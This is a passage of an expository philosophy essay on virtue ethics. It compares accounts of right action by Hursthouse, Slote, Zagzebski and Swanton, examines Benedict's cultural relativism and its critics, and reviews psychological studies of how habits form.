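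If Ross is right, Rosa does everything duty requires when she hands back a purse, even if she does it purely from habit. Her act would be morally better if she did it because it was right, which Ross thought was the best motive anyone could have. But her duty to return the purse depends on whose it is, not on her character.

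## Does good character explain why an act is right?

Anyone who holds the priority claim must disagree with Ross. If acts are right because of their relation to good character, then facts about ownership cannot fully explain why Rosa ought to return the purse. Four philosophers have tried to say exactly what this relation is, but they disagree about whether it depends on anyone's actual character and, if so, whose.

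### Four accounts of right action

Rosalind Hursthouse gave the best-known account in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). On her view, as Copp and Sobel report it, an act is right if and only if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. To find out whether Colin should return the purse, we ask what an honest and kind person would do in his place, whatever Colin's own character is like.

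For Michael Slote, whether Colin acts rightly depends on Colin's own motive. Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, summarises Slote's view that an act is right if and only if it expresses an admirable motive, or at least expresses no deplorable one. Slote most admires caring that is balanced between the people one is close to and everyone else.

Linda Zagzebski, whose definitions Swanton quotes, calls an act right if someone with virtuous motives and a virtuous person's understanding of the situation *might* do it in similar circumstances. The act is a duty if that person *would* do it. This leaves room for choice, since a generous woman with a free evening might help at a food bank or visit a lonely uncle, and neither is her duty. In later work, Zagzebski called this person the *phronimos*, Aristotle's word for someone with practical wisdom, and held that people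 learn what good character is from exemplars they admire. An act is wrong if the *phronimos* characteristically would not do it and would feel guilty if he did.

Swanton bases her account of right action on the virtues instead of a virtuous person. Each virtue has a target. The target of generosity, for example, is to share time, talents or possessions in ways that benefit others. An act is generous if it hits that target, and it is right if and only if it is virtuous overall. Swanton takes "virtuous overall" to mean the best act available, or one of several equally good ones. She calls lesser acts "all right" unless they are vicious overall.

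An act can hit a virtue's target without producing a good result. Someone who keeps trying hits the target of determination even if she fails. An act can also hit the target without coming from a virtuous character. Swanton bases this on Aristotle's distinction between doing a just act and acting as a just person does. The girl who returns a purse because her mother tells her to has already hit the target of justice.

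Rosa, Colin, Dora and Leah act rightly on all four accounts. To see where the accounts differ, suppose a fifth finder, Victor, notices a neighbour he hates has also spotted the purse. He gives it back to the woman only so that his neighbour won't get it.

| | What makes an act right | The first four finders | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hursthouse | A virtuous person, acting in character, would do it | Right, because an honest person would return the purse | Right, for the same reason |
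| Slote | The person's own motive is admirable, or at least not deplorable | Right, because none of them acts from a bad motive | Wrong, because he acts from spite |
| Zagzebski | A wise and well-motivated person might do it | Right, and also their duty | Right, but not for the right reason |
| Swanton | It hits the targets of the virtues overall | Right, because the owner gets her purse back | Probably right, though also spiteful |

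Slote's verdict on Victor is hard to accept. If Victor acted wrongly, he might fairly ask what he should have done instead. Keeping the purse would have been theft, and leaving it for his neighbour would have cost the woman her money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Michael Brady's criticism that Slote has trouble distinguishing doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons.

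Slote's critics add that, on his view, a thoroughly malevolent person could never do anything right, since whatever he did would express his malevolence. Slote answered that such a person could still refrain from hurting someone, and that this would not express malevolence. Copp and Sobel think he cannot consistently give this answer, because he judges acts by a person's total motivation. Their example is Marisa Coulter, a cruel and corrupt woman in a Philip Pullman novel who gives her life to save her daughter. Slote would have to call her sacrifice wrong. They suggest that he should judge acts only by the motives that cause them. This would make Coulter's sacrifice right, since she acted from love, but it would not help Victor.

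Swanton lets motives count in some situations. A large gift to people in desperate need may be generous even if the donor grumbles, while a present to a friend may not be generous if the giver is plainly hostile. Returning lost property is more like relieving need, because the woman wants her purse and it matters little to her what Victor thinks of his neighbour.

### When a virtuous person gets it wrong

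A patient mother may snap at her son after a sleepless night. Hursthouse defines right action only by what virtuous people do in character, so her definition doesn't make the outburst right. Tiredness explains the outburst, so we can call it out of character without first deciding that it was wrong.

Ignorance raises another problem. Suppose the woman Leah runs after stole the purse. Leah can't know this, and a virtuous person in her position would also have run after the woman. Hursthouse's definition therefore seems to make it right to hand the money to a thief. Slote would reach the same verdict, because Leah means well. He stresses that caring people try to find out the facts, but Leah had no reason to investigate.

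In a larger example from Swanton, wise and cautious officials might restrict genetically modified crops because nobody yet knows whether they are safe. If the crops turn out to be harmless, the officials will have deprived people of cheaper food. No amount of practical wisdom makes up for what nobody knows. Swanton would say that the officials, like Leah, missed their target without being to blame.

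Thomas Hurka suggests repairing the definition by asking instead what a *fully informed* virtuous person would do. She would know about the theft and keep the purse for its real owner. But nobody is fully informed. Curzer (2023) already objects that Hursthouse's original definition appeals to an ideal that real people can only approximate, and adding complete knowledge makes that ideal even harder to approximate.

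### The habitual liar

The American philosopher Robert Johnson raised a different objection in 2003. Stichter (2010), in *Virtues, Skills, and Right Action*, describes his main example, a habitual liar who wants to stop. The liar starts writing down every lie he tells, to make himself more aware of what he is doing. This seems to be just what he should do, but a completely honest person would have no lies to write down. The argument runs:

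1. According to Hursthouse, an act is right only if a fully virtuous person would characteristically do it.
2. A fully virtuous person would never keep a list of her own lies.
3. So it is not right for the liar to keep one.
4. But it is right for him to keep one.
5. So Hursthouse's account is false.

There are many similar cases. *Virtues for the Imperfect* (Nieswandt and Hlobil, 2018) mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he could not trust himself to resist the Sirens. It also mentions a squash player with such a bad temper that he should not go up to shake his opponent's hand, although a virtuous player would. Johnson found support in Aristotle, who advised learners to lean towards the vice opposite to their own, which virtuous people do not need to do.

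One way to save the account is to say that the right act is whatever a virtuous person would *advise*. Johnson replied that virtuous people may be like native speakers, who know what sounds right but often cannot explain the grammar or teach the language. A woman who has never been tempted to lie may not know how a liar could stop. Copp and Sobel avoid this problem by asking what a fully informed virtuous person would *want* the liar to do, since someone with full information would know how liars reform.

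Cullity (1999), in *Virtue ethics, theory, and warrant*, argues that a person's circumstances include his past failings and the ones he can expect. We should therefore imagine a virtuous person with the liar's history, who knows he will have the liar's psychology again as soon as he has decided what to do. He would keep the list. He would also make amends to the people he had deceived, which someone with a spotless past would never have to do.

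Nieswandt and Hlobil reach a similar result by arguing that virtuous people have dispositions they never use. An honest woman may never lie, but if she fell into the habit, she would try to break it. The right act for a habitual liar is what she would do in his position, even though she would then no longer be fully virtuous. This is plausible if she has only just started lying. After twenty years, she might well have lost the disposition to reform, and Cullity's version handles that case better.

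Tiberius instead proposes in *How to Think About Virtue and Right* that an act is right if it accords with the reasons that would guide a virtuous person. The liar and the honest woman do different things, but both may care about treating people with respect. McAleer (2010) objects in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* that reasons this general could guide someone to almost any act. His example is the television series *Dexter*, in which a police detective and her brother, a serial killer who murders unpunished criminals, both want justice and a safer city.

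Russell (2008), in *That "Ought" Does Not Imply "Right"*, would reject step 4 of Johnson's argument. He reserves "right" for acts that deserve approval as excellent. On his view, the liar ought to keep a list of his lies, but keeping it isn't right because it isn't admirable. Van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, points out that Russell still has to explain why the liar ought to keep the list.

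Van Zyl suggests that people with bad characters should sometimes focus on avoiding what a vicious person would do. For example, a man who gets drunk and loses his temper at parties should not act on a virtuous guest's thought that it would be lovely to see everyone. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that nobody could be vicious in every way, since a person cannot be both cowardly and rash about the same thing, and that someone with only some vices will often do the right thing. Avoiding vice is good advice for the man at the party, but it does not define wrongness in general.

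Johnson's objection defeats Hursthouse's original definition if "right" means what a person should do. The versions by Cullity and by Copp and Sobel avoid this objection, and both still refer to a virtuous person.

### Which comes first?

A definition could pick out all the right acts without explaining what makes them right. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can similarly ask whether returning a lost purse is right because a virtuous person would do it, or whether a virtuous person would do it because it is right.

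Copp and Sobel accept that an act is right if and only if a fully informed virtuous person would want it done, but they deny that her wanting it makes it right. Suppose you see someone drowning and could easily save her. You ought to do it because otherwise her life will be wasted, and that is also why a virtuous person would want you to. You ought to save her even if your only motive would be malice towards whoever threw her in. Copp and Sobel compare virtue to a telescope, which helps people see what matters. They think Hursthouse and Slote treat it more like a searchlight, as if the world would have no moral features without it.

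Slote could answer, as Copp and Sobel suggest, that a virtuous person might give water to a desperately thirsty man because doing so would be compassionate. She need not think about what is right or what virtuous people do. But if someone asks why giving him water would be compassionate, the obvious answer is that he is thirsty, which is a fact about him that would be true even if nobody nearby had any compassion.

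Copp and Sobel also suspect that Slote secretly relies on judgements about acts. They imagine someone who would kill up to two strangers to save a person she loves, but would not kill two to save a friend. Her concern for others is balanced in a way. But people can say they do not admire her while knowing almost nothing else about her character, because they think the killing is wrong.

Cullity separates the question of what makes an act right from the question of what entitles someone to believe it is right. He doubts that good character answers the first. For example, devotion to a friend counts as loyalty only if it is not excessive; otherwise it is partisanship. If an act has to be morally unobjectionable before it can express a virtue, the virtue can hardly be what makes it right.

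Cullity thinks character does help with the second question. When moral reasons conflict and no rule settles the matter, evidence that a well-informed virtuous person would do an act entitles us to judge that it is right. But the virtuous person's choice doesn't make the act right, just as a good doctor's diagnosis may be an excellent reason to believe that a child has measles but doesn't cause the measles.

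Hursthouse has a better defence than the searchlight comparison suggests. Copp and Sobel themselves report that she does not try to explain benefit or the human good entirely in terms of right character. So she can agree that the drowning woman's life matters whether or not anyone virtuous is there to see it. She needs virtue to explain only the overall verdict that an act is right.

The claim that good character explains why an act is right adds little in the drowning case, because one fact settles what to do. It is more plausible at the housing office, where Rosa has to choose between a desperate man and a family who have waited longer. If McDowell is right that nobody can rank such concerns in advance, perhaps the right choice is whatever a wise person would choose after giving each concern its due weight. But if each concern has a due weight, the wise person is recognizing a choice that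 is already right. The claim is most convincing when the reasons are so evenly balanced that two wise people might choose differently, and Zagzebski's definition allows both to be right.

### Rules about virtues

Critics of virtue ethics have often complained that it offers no guidance about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the complaint with a student whose parents want her to study engineering, but who would rather study music. Asking what Socrates would have studied would not help her.

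Hursthouse replied that every virtue gives people something to do and every vice something to avoid. She called these instructions "v-rules", such as "Do what is honest" and "Do not do what is uncharitable". Vice words are especially useful because there are so many of them. The student might realise that it would be feeble to give up music just to avoid an argument, or ungrateful to let her parents pay for a course she does not intend to finish.

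In *Virtue Ethics and Practical Guidance*, Baker gives an ancient example of how a virtue word can guide someone. A father was so upset by his daughter's illness that he ran away from her, and he believed he had acted out of affection. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus asked him whether the girl's mother and nurse, who also loved her, should have left too. If everyone had shown affection this way, the girl would have been alone. The father came to see that if he loved her, he should stay.

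The rules of virtue ethics, such as "do what is honest" and "do what is kind", can conflict when the truth would hurt someone. Ross's duties can conflict too, and many consequentialists do not offer their criterion of rightness as a method for making decisions. The objection that virtue ethics gives too little guidance is therefore a weak reason to prefer either of these theories.

But v-rules do not help establish the priority claim. The liar needs to know what honesty requires of someone who keeps lying. Nieswandt and Hlobil argue that if an honest act is whatever a virtuous person would choose, the rule "Do what is honest" raises Johnson's problem again. Defining honesty as not deceiving people could give him a more useful answer, but then the rule depends on a description of acts.

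Theophrastus, a follower of Aristotle, also put reasons before virtue in his argument against eating meat. According to Baker, he pointed to the pain of hunted animals and argued that they have a value of their own. He thought giving up meat would make people more temperate, but only because of the reasons that made eating it wrong.

### Abandoning "right" and "wrong"

Elizabeth Anscombe would have considered the search for a definition of right action a mistake. She wrote in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that the concepts of moral obligation and moral duty "ought to be jettisoned" (quoted in Rachels, *The Ethics of Virtue*, 1978). She would have preferred people to say "untruthful" or "unjust" instead of "morally wrong".

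Talbot Brewer made a similar argument in 2009. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that modern ideas of right and wrong carry unwanted assumptions. Some presuppose a divine or moral law, and others define obligation by contrast with self-interest. Brewer thinks virtue ethicists can still ask how to live, and even what to do, by considering which acts are brave or cruel and which are better or worse.

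This works well for Victor, whose act was honest in one way and spiteful in another. Asking whether it was also "right" may add nothing. Copp and Sobel object that people need an overall verdict when such descriptions conflict. Rosa cannot give the flat to both applicants, however carefully she describes what would be kind and what would be fair. Brewer can reply that she should ask which choice is better. But the question of order then applies to words like "better" and "unjust" instead of "right". Keeping the purse would be unjust, and the natural explanation is that it belongs to someone else.

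Some virtue ethicists also hope that giving up moral obligation will make ethics less oppressive. Bernard Williams criticised what he called "the morality system", whose purpose is to shelter life from luck. In Kant's version, only a good will ultimately matters, and everyone can have one however unlucky they are. Williams thought this system demands too much and alienates people from the projects that give their lives meaning.

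Queloz and van Ackeren, in *Virtue Ethics and the Morality System*, argue that the Stoics similarly tried to shelter life from luck, using the ideas of virtue and well-being instead of Kant's special notion of obligation. Having to sacrifice everything else to virtue leaves a person no better off than having to sacrifice it to duty.

### Good character without habit

Even if the priority claim were true, it would not show that habits make acts right. None of the four accounts mentions habit. Slote refers to motives, and Zagzebski to both motives and understanding. Swanton's targets do not depend on how anyone acquired the ability to hit them.

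Hursthouse's account of right action refers to a virtuous person. Copp and Sobel report that she and Julia Annas both think virtue shapes how people reason as well as how they act. Baker quotes Annas as calling virtue "a disposition to act, exercised through the agent's practical reasoning" and denying that it is merely a product of past behaviour.

Hursthouse's definition could be rewritten to say that an act is right if and only if a person with good habits would do it from habit. On this version, if Rosa saw a thief drop a stolen purse, it would be right for her to hand it back to him, because her habit would lead her to do so. If a cash machine gave her too much money for the first time, nothing she could do would be right, because she would have no habit to act on.

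The liar would fare even worse. He is trying to break a habit by paying attention to what he says, and Stichter cites research suggesting that people need deliberate attention to overcome old habits. If the liar keeps his list long enough, telling the truth may become a habit too. But starting the list was right on the first day, when his only relevant habit was lying.

The rewritten definition also depends on the word "good", since habits can be bad. If good habits are the ones that lead to right acts, then rightness explains which habits are good, and the priority claim is false. If they are the ones that express good motives and sound judgement, then motives and judgement explain why the act is right, and it makes no difference how often the person has done it before.

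## Is morality only the set of habits that a society approves?

Anyone who defines right action in terms of good habits has to say which habits are good. According to the convention claim, they are the ones a society approves of. Ruth Benedict, who gave the claim its best-known wording, arrived at it while writing about psychiatry.

### Benedict's evidence

In *Anthropology and the Abnormal*, Benedict argued that one society may honour people whom another considers mentally ill. Among the Shasta of California, for example, women who fell into trances became powerful healers. She took her most striking examples from other anthropologists' reports on two societies.

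On the Melanesian island of Dobu, people constantly suspected one another of sorcery and poisoning. Someone who received a gift would politely ask how he was to repay it if the giver now poisoned him. Neighbours laughed at one cheerful man who liked to help people and thought he was crazy, though they did not think this about men who sometimes ran at others with a knife.

Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, chiefs competed to shame one another by giving away or destroying property. They treated even a death in the family as an insult. When one chief's sister and niece did not return from a journey, a war party found seven men and two children asleep, killed them, and "felt good" afterwards. Benedict stressed that such killings were not revenge, since nobody tried to connect the victims with the original deaths.

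Ruth Benedict compared moral codes with languages. Each language uses only some of the sounds people can make, and each society likewise approves of only some of the ways people can behave. She concluded that "normal" means what a society has approved, and that the idea of the normal is a variant of the idea of the good. She wrote that people prefer to say "It is morally good" rather than "It is habitual", but that "historically the two phrases are synonymous".

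"Morally good" and "habitual" can hardly be synonymous today, because societies often disapprove of common habits and approve of rare acts. Many people habitually gossip in societies that disapprove of it. Hardly anyone gives a kidney to a stranger, but many people admire those who do. Benedict's definition of morality as "socially approved habits" rightly excludes gossip, but it also excludes kidney donation. To include the donation, she would have to say that morality consists of whatever a society approves, habitual or not. She may have meant only that moral ideas began as customs, but that would not make morality merely a matter of convention.

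### Sumner and Nietzsche on custom

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner had defended a similar view in *Folkways* (1906). Folkways are a group's customary ways of meeting its needs, such as hunting, marrying and treating the sick. They grow, unplanned, out of small acts that many people repeat. Sumner called them mores once people believed that the group's welfare depended on them. He wrote that "the notion of right is in the folkways" and is not an outside standard for testing them, in a passage that the philosopher James Rachels quotes in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (1999). In *The Mores of the Present and the Future*, Sumner wrote that people can hardly criticise their mores, "for they are our law of right".

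Sumner also explains why customs seem right to the people who follow them. But he wrote, too, that tradition carries the authority of ancestral ghosts. In a *Review of Folkways by William Graham Sumner*, the philosopher James Tufts asked whether Sumner meant to stress habit or the ancestors. The difference matters because people who follow a custom to please their ancestors have a reason for it. When they call the custom right, they mean more than that they usually follow it.

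Sumner called mores good when they suited a society's circumstances, and he thought some customs, such as bans on eating plentiful foods, did harm. A society can approve of a harmful custom, so he was judging customs by something other than approval.

In *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche described morality as "nothing other (therefore no more!) than obedience to customs". He emphasised obedience more than habit. In early societies, he thought, people followed a custom because tradition commanded it. Anyone who followed it because it was useful counted as immoral, even if the custom had begun for that reason. Some rules seemed to have no purpose except to keep people obeying. He reported that the Kamchadals of eastern Siberia put to death anyone who scraped snow off his shoes with a knife.

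Nietzsche thought some communities gave most credit to people who obeyed custom often, and others to people who obeyed it when it was hardest. If custom required people to return purses, the second kind of community would rank Dora, who has to resist keeping the cash, above Rosa, who returns purses routinely and without effort.

Nietzsche did not recommend the morality of custom. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that accepting a belief just because it is customary means being "dishonest, cowardly, lazy". In the *Second Essay* of *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he did credit custom with making people predictable enough to keep promises. In both places he judged custom by a standard other than custom, which would be impossible if custom were the only standard of value.

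### From different customs to the meaning of "good"

Benedict did not set out her reasoning in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. Different societies approve of different habits.
2. In each society, people call a habit morally good when their society approves of it.
3. So "morally good" means "habitual and approved by the society".

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. People call a statement true when they believe it, and they believe different things, but "true" does not mean "what we believe". Rachels makes a related point about a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. The Persian king Darius found that Greeks were horrified at the idea of eating their dead fathers, while the Callatians, who ate theirs, were horrified at the idea of burning them. One or both sides could still have been mistaken. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but that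 does not make its shape a matter of opinion.

The first premise may also exaggerate how much societies disagree. Rachels imagines people who refuse to eat cows because they believe a cow may be somebody's grandmother. They agree with other people that eating one's grandmother is wrong, and disagree only about whether a cow could be her. Similarly, Benedict reports that the islanders of Dobu regarded a good crop as a confession of theft, because they believed that people used magic to draw yams out of their neighbours' gardens. They disapproved of theft, as most people do, but had unusual beliefs about how it happened.

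The Kwakiutl killings are harder to explain this way, since no odd belief about the nine sleepers made it seem fair to kill them. *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) gives more examples relativists use, including disagreements about eating animals and sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred.

Rachels argues that every society must care for its infants, expect people to tell the truth and forbid murder, because it could not survive otherwise. This seems right, but a society can survive even if it protects only its own members and kills outsiders. Benedict allowed that all human beings might share "a modicum" of right and wrong. If Rachels's argument is the only evidence for this, the shared morality may not include any duties to strangers.

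The second premise is doubtful too. In the town where finders keep what they find, a girl might say, "It is our custom, but is it right?" Her neighbours might think the answer obvious, but they would understand the question. If "right" meant "approved by our custom", she would have answered her own question by saying that it was their custom.

To learn what people mean by moral claims, researchers have asked them whether both sides in a moral disagreement could be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), many people say that only one side could be, but a significant number disagree. People are more likely to say that only one side could be right when the disagreement is about robbery rather than abortion, and when both sides come from the same culture. Relativists can take some encouragement from these findings, but the findings do not suggest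 that everyone who calls an act wrong is describing local opinion.

A relativist could give up the claim about meaning and say instead that goodness turns out to be social approval, as water turned out to be H2O. The girl's question would then make sense, just as it once made sense to ask whether water was an element. But chemists had evidence that water is H2O, and the variety of customs is not similar evidence for relativism, because it is equally compatible with some customs being wrong.

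### The reformer

Suppose the girl starts running after people to return their purses. If the convention claim is true, she acts wrongly at first because her neighbours disapprove, and the same act becomes right thirty years later, when she has persuaded most of them. But the owners were just as upset in the first year as in the thirtieth, and her reason for helping them never changed. It is very hard to believe that returning the purses was wrong until most of her neighbours approved.

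Nietzsche thought that people with original ideas had always seemed evil to their communities and often to themselves, and that some had to go mad, or pretend to, before they dared to break a custom. If morality is only the set of habits that a society approves, they were right to feel guilty.

Rachels argues that if morality were only a society's code, a South African who wondered in 1975 whether apartheid was right would have needed only to check whether it conformed to that code. Rachels adds that a cultural relativist can approve of reformers who hold a society to ideals it already has, but not of those who challenge the ideals. Relativists also have difficulty saying that a society has made moral progress, for example by giving women the right to own property and vote, because the older society met its own standards.

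Benedict urged societies to be more tolerant of unusual people, and hoped they would one day examine their own standards critically. But if a society's approval determines what is good, the people of Dobu did nothing wrong by laughing at their helpful neighbour. She could answer that tolerance is good for people's mental health. That is a sensible reason, but it applies whether or not a society approves of tolerance.

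### How relativists can reply

The most useful reply distinguishes a society's deepest standards from its current opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a relativist can define moral truth by what those standards imply, so most people in a society may be mistaken about its morality. Americans who argued against slavery before the Civil War could then have been right at the time, because they drew on values their opponents also held. Similarly, the girl might point out that her neighbours already condemn pickpockets for the distress they cause.

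Appealing to a society's deepest values can justify many reformers, but not those whose society has no value that supports them. The relativist must also explain why a society's deepest standards have authority over someone who rejects them. People's agreement to the standards may not be enough, because a powerful few may have dictated the terms. Most people also belong to several groups at once. Someone whose religion and country disagree about abortion cannot find out what is right by asking what "the society" approves.

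Pérez-Navarro (2023), in *Friends with the good*, defends a different kind of relativism, in which the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. People today can then say that defenders of slavery were simply wrong, even about their own time, and still admit that they themselves may later change their minds. He argues that only this kind of relativism makes it rational to speak of moral progress.

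His view explains well how people talk about the past, but anyone who brought slavery back could use the same method to call that progress. It also departs from the claim that morality is only the set of habits a society approves, because a person can assess a custom without sharing the society's opinion of it.

In his later work, Wong moves even further from the view that morality is only the set of habits a society approves. He thinks there can be more than one true morality, since societies may rank values such as individual rights and the good of the community differently. But he also argues that any true morality has to help people cooperate and flourish, which rules out some moralities and means that a society can be wrong to approve of a habit.

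### How virtue ethicists tell good habits from bad

Virtue ethicists cannot rely on a society's approval to identify virtues either. The Kwakiutl admired chiefs who humiliated their rivals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the common remark that courage lets a desperado do more harm than he could if he were timid. If right acts are those a virtuous person would do, virtue ethicists have to say which admired traits are virtues.

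Aristotle's followers can reply that the desperado lacks practical wisdom, so he has at most a natural boldness and not the virtue of courage. This reply is good but incomplete, because practically wise people are supposed to know what is worthwhile in life, and the Kwakiutl had different views about what that is.

Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse looked for a standard in human nature. They held that virtues are traits people need in order to flourish, and that facts about the human species limit what flourishing can be, just as facts about elephants limit what counts as a good life for an elephant. Human beings are social animals with impulses to cooperate and help one another, so a person who cannot trust or care for anyone is missing something that human beings need.

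Dobu fits this account well. According to Benedict, the islanders could not share food or even seed, nearly starved for some months before each harvest, and never left a cooking pot unwatched. An islander could see what was wrong with living like that as well as a foreigner could.

Bernard Williams raised the main objection to basing morality on human nature. Modern biologists reject Aristotle's belief that nature sets a purpose for human beings. Williams suspected that, without such a purpose, philosophers who appeal to human nature just read their own values into it. Foot and Hursthouse accepted that flourishing is partly a moral idea, but argued that it also depends on facts about what human beings need, which people cannot make up.

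Their answer works better against Dobu than against the Kwakiutl, who were rich, energetic and artistically gifted. Benedict saw no signs of a sick civilisation among them. The obvious objection to the killings is that they harmed the victims, whether or not the killers flourished. Hursthouse could reply that nobody flourishes without justice, but a Kwakiutl chief would have disagreed, and biology alone does not prove him wrong. Foot eventually conceded that some moral disagreements have no answer that holds for every society, though she still thought it objectively true that the Nazis' attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong.

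Martha Nussbaum starts from experiences that all human beings share, such as fear, bodily appetites, and the need to distribute resources and manage property. She defines a virtue as whatever it takes to live well in one of these areas, so courage is the virtue of handling fear well. On this view, a warrior and a pacifist can both value courage and disagree about what it requires. They have a common subject to argue about, which they lack on Benedict's account.

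But people can face the same question and answer it differently. Everyone has bodily appetites, and people have responded to them with everything from strict self-denial to the pursuit of pleasure. The town where finders keep what they find also has a way of managing property, and Nussbaum would need to show that it is a bad one. She accepted that a virtue may have more than one correct form, depending partly on a community's practices, but allowing more forms leaves her fewer customs to criticise.

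Alasdair MacIntyre gave tradition a much larger role. He thought that different cultures embody different virtues, and that people learn, within a particular tradition, to reason about how to live. But he also argued that people can sometimes imagine their way into a rival tradition and recognise that it is rationally superior to their own, which separates his view from relativism. Suppose a family moves to the finders' town from a place where people return what they find. Their new neighbours have long complained that nobody dares to carry money, and have blamed careless owners. If the neighbours learn to see the problem as the family does, they may realise that their own custom caused it.

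Relativists reply that this will happen only sometimes. The townspeople had a problem that their own tradition could not solve. If they had been content, or if only outsiders had lost their purses, they might have understood the newcomers perfectly and still seen no reason to change.

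## What does psychology show about moral habits and stable character?

Most virtue ethicists think that training can produce virtues and that virtuous people act well in very different circumstances. Psychologists can test both ideas. They know much more about how people come to floss or go to the gym without thinking than about how people come to tell the truth. Their experiments on how consistently people behave have led some philosophers to doubt that many people have virtues.

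### How much of daily life is habit?

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. Seventy students did this for one day in the first study, and another 209 did it for two days in the second. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place. By that standard, 35% of behaviours were habits in the first study and 43% in the second, where students could list several things they were doing at once. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits—A Repeat Performance*, put the share at about 45% for students and other adults.

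People tended to think about something else while they acted from habit. In the first study, students were thinking about what they were doing during 40% of their habits, compared with 70% of their other behaviours. One student, while cooking, was thinking that *Friends* would be on in half an hour. Habits might be easier things to do, so the researchers also looked only at watching television and driving, which were habits for some students and not for others, and the difference remained. James hoped that habit would free people's higher powers of mind for their proper work. It does seem to free their attention, though they may not use it for that work.

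People can do something daily in the same place without doing it automatically, so Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked people directly about habit. Six times a day for a week, they prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia to report what they were doing, and whether habit had led them to start it or was helping them carry it out. A woman might deliberately decide to visit a friend, then drive there out of habit. Habit had prompted 65% of the behaviours and helped people carry out 88%. These figures are higher than the earlier ones, but the researchers measured habit differently, so the difference does not show that life has become more habitual since 2002.

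People also intended 76% of what they were doing. Habit prompted 65% of the behaviours, and since the two figures add up to 141%, at least 41% must have been both intended and prompted by habit. This overlap is a difficulty for the view that habit and intention are opposed, although it doesn't show how much the intentions influenced what people did.

Very little of this concerns morality. Wood and her colleagues sorted the students' behaviours into types such as schoolwork, entertainment, eating, washing and travel, but had none for moral acts. A diary like this would be a poor way to detect them anyway, because acting morally often means doing some other activity in a certain way. A student who wrote "talking to a friend" may have been comforting the friend or lying to her. The researchers classed 47% of social interactions as habits, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those interactions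 were habitually honest.

People seem to give themselves less credit for their habits than for their other behaviours. Students in the first study felt proud of 13% of their habits and 23% of their other behaviours. Students in the second study also considered their habits less important to their goals and less revealing of who they were than their other behaviours. These findings offer at most limited support for Kant's doubts about habit, because a student who takes no pride in brushing her teeth might still be proud of always keeping her word.

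Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied a moral behaviour, helping, in an online experiment with 809 adults. They also followed 112 students' coffee drinking. The strength of people's habits predicted what they did at least as well as inner states such as mood, yet people mostly explained their behaviour by their inner states. If this is true of helping in general, it complicates the view that Leah's reason for running after the woman is whatever she would say if asked. She could sincerely mention the lost money even if she ran mostly out of habit.

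### How long does a habit take to form?

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose something healthy to do once a day, linked to a regular event. One chose to eat fruit with lunch, and another to run for fifteen minutes before dinner. For 84 days the volunteers reported whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt on a scale from 0 to 42.

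The researchers expected early repetitions to make more difference than later ones. They fitted this curve to each person's ratings:

*y* = *a* − *b*e^(−*cx*)

Here *y* is how automatic the behaviour feels on day *x*, *a* is the level at which it stops rising, *b* is the distance from the starting level to *a*, and *c* is the speed of the change. The median values were 35 for *a*, 30 for *b* and 0.042 for *c*. Someone with these values would start at 5 and reach about 15 after ten days, 22 after twenty and 33 after sixty. The curve never reaches its plateau, so the researchers calculated the day on which each person would reach 95% of *a*, which is *x* = ln(20*b*/*a*)/*c*. Someone with the median values would take about 68 days.

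The volunteers took a median of 66 days to form a habit, but the times ranged from 18 to 254. The longest times are projections, since the study lasted only 84 days. The curve used to estimate these times fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, and many of the others had practised less regularly. Lally and her colleagues found that missing a single day made almost no difference, contrary to James's view that a person forming a habit should never miss one. This should comfort anyone trying to become more patient.

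Researchers do not know whether patience develops along the same curve. Almost all the volunteers chose something to eat, drink or do for exercise, and *Time to Form a Habit*, a 2024 review, covers studies of similar behaviours, such as flossing and stretching. These are much simpler than being fair to a colleague. Lally and her colleagues also acknowledged that their questions could not distinguish a habit from the automatic pursuit of a goal, which Snow thinks made Sam patient.

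In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) used records of behaviour instead of questionnaires: more than 12 million of gym attendance and more than 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Machine Learning Reveals About Forming a Healthy Habit* reports that the records came from over 60,000 gym members and 5,200 health workers at 30 hospitals. A computer program looked for features of each person's circumstances that predicted their behaviour, and the researchers treated growing predictability as a sign that a habit was forming. According to Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*, the gym habit took about six months to form on average, and the handwashing habit a few weeks.

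Of the habits in these studies, handwashing is the closest to a moral one, since a nurse who washes her hands at the door of a ward protects her patients. The habit may form quickly partly because its cue is always the same, whereas honesty has no such consistent cue. Elden (2026), in *Micro-Discipline*, argues that forming habits does not fully explain conduct such as meeting one's obligations, because people have to keep paying attention and making an effort. Elden offers a theory and no new data, but the handwashing results fit it.

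Buyalskaya and colleagues also found that the more predictable gym-goers responded less to a programme designed to make them go more often. This insensitivity to incentives could be good or bad in a moral habit. A nurse who washes her hands whatever the incentives will do it even when nobody is checking. But if Rosa returns purses without responding to changed circumstances, she will return one even to a thief.

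### Children who cheated and seminarians who hurried

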